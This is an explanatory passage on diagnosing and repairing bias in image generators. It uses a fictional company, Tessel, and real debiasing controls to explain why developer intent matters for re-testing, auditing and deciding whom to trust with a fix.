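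A developer would need to repeat all three parts whenever it changed the model, the reward model or the rewriting rules. If a product failed, the developer could often find where to make the repair by switching off one component at a time and rerunning the failed prompts.

### When intent matters to the repair

Knowing the mechanism is usually enough to fix the current version of a product. If a generator draws soldiers correctly without prompt rewriting and incorrectly with it, the developer should narrow the rewriting rule. That change works whether the engineers wrote the rule out of political conviction or because they were in a hurry.

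Intent is more useful for predicting whether the fault will return. Suppose Tessel, the fictional company whose reward model removed women from its pictures of engineers, switches to a more balanced model. If its managers had wanted only men, they might quietly reverse the change once attention faded, so somebody outside the company should keep testing. If they had only wanted pleasing pictures, they would have no reason to reverse it, but their next reward model could bring the skew back by accident. Automatically counting the men and women in its pictures before each release would probably be enough. If they had seen the skew and launched anyway to meet a deadline, counting again would help only if someone had the authority to delay the launch.

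A developer's intent also matters when deciding whom to trust with a repair. The user of the 2023 steering system can choose a 70–30 split as easily as an even one, and Friedrich and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use it to make a bias worse. FairFlow's operator can likewise choose which group to favour and how often. Such controls are quick and easy to change, which helps a developer that made an honest mistake. But a developer that has hidden its aims could pass a test and then change the setting, so a buyer or regulator would have good reason to demand a record of every change and to test the product without warning.
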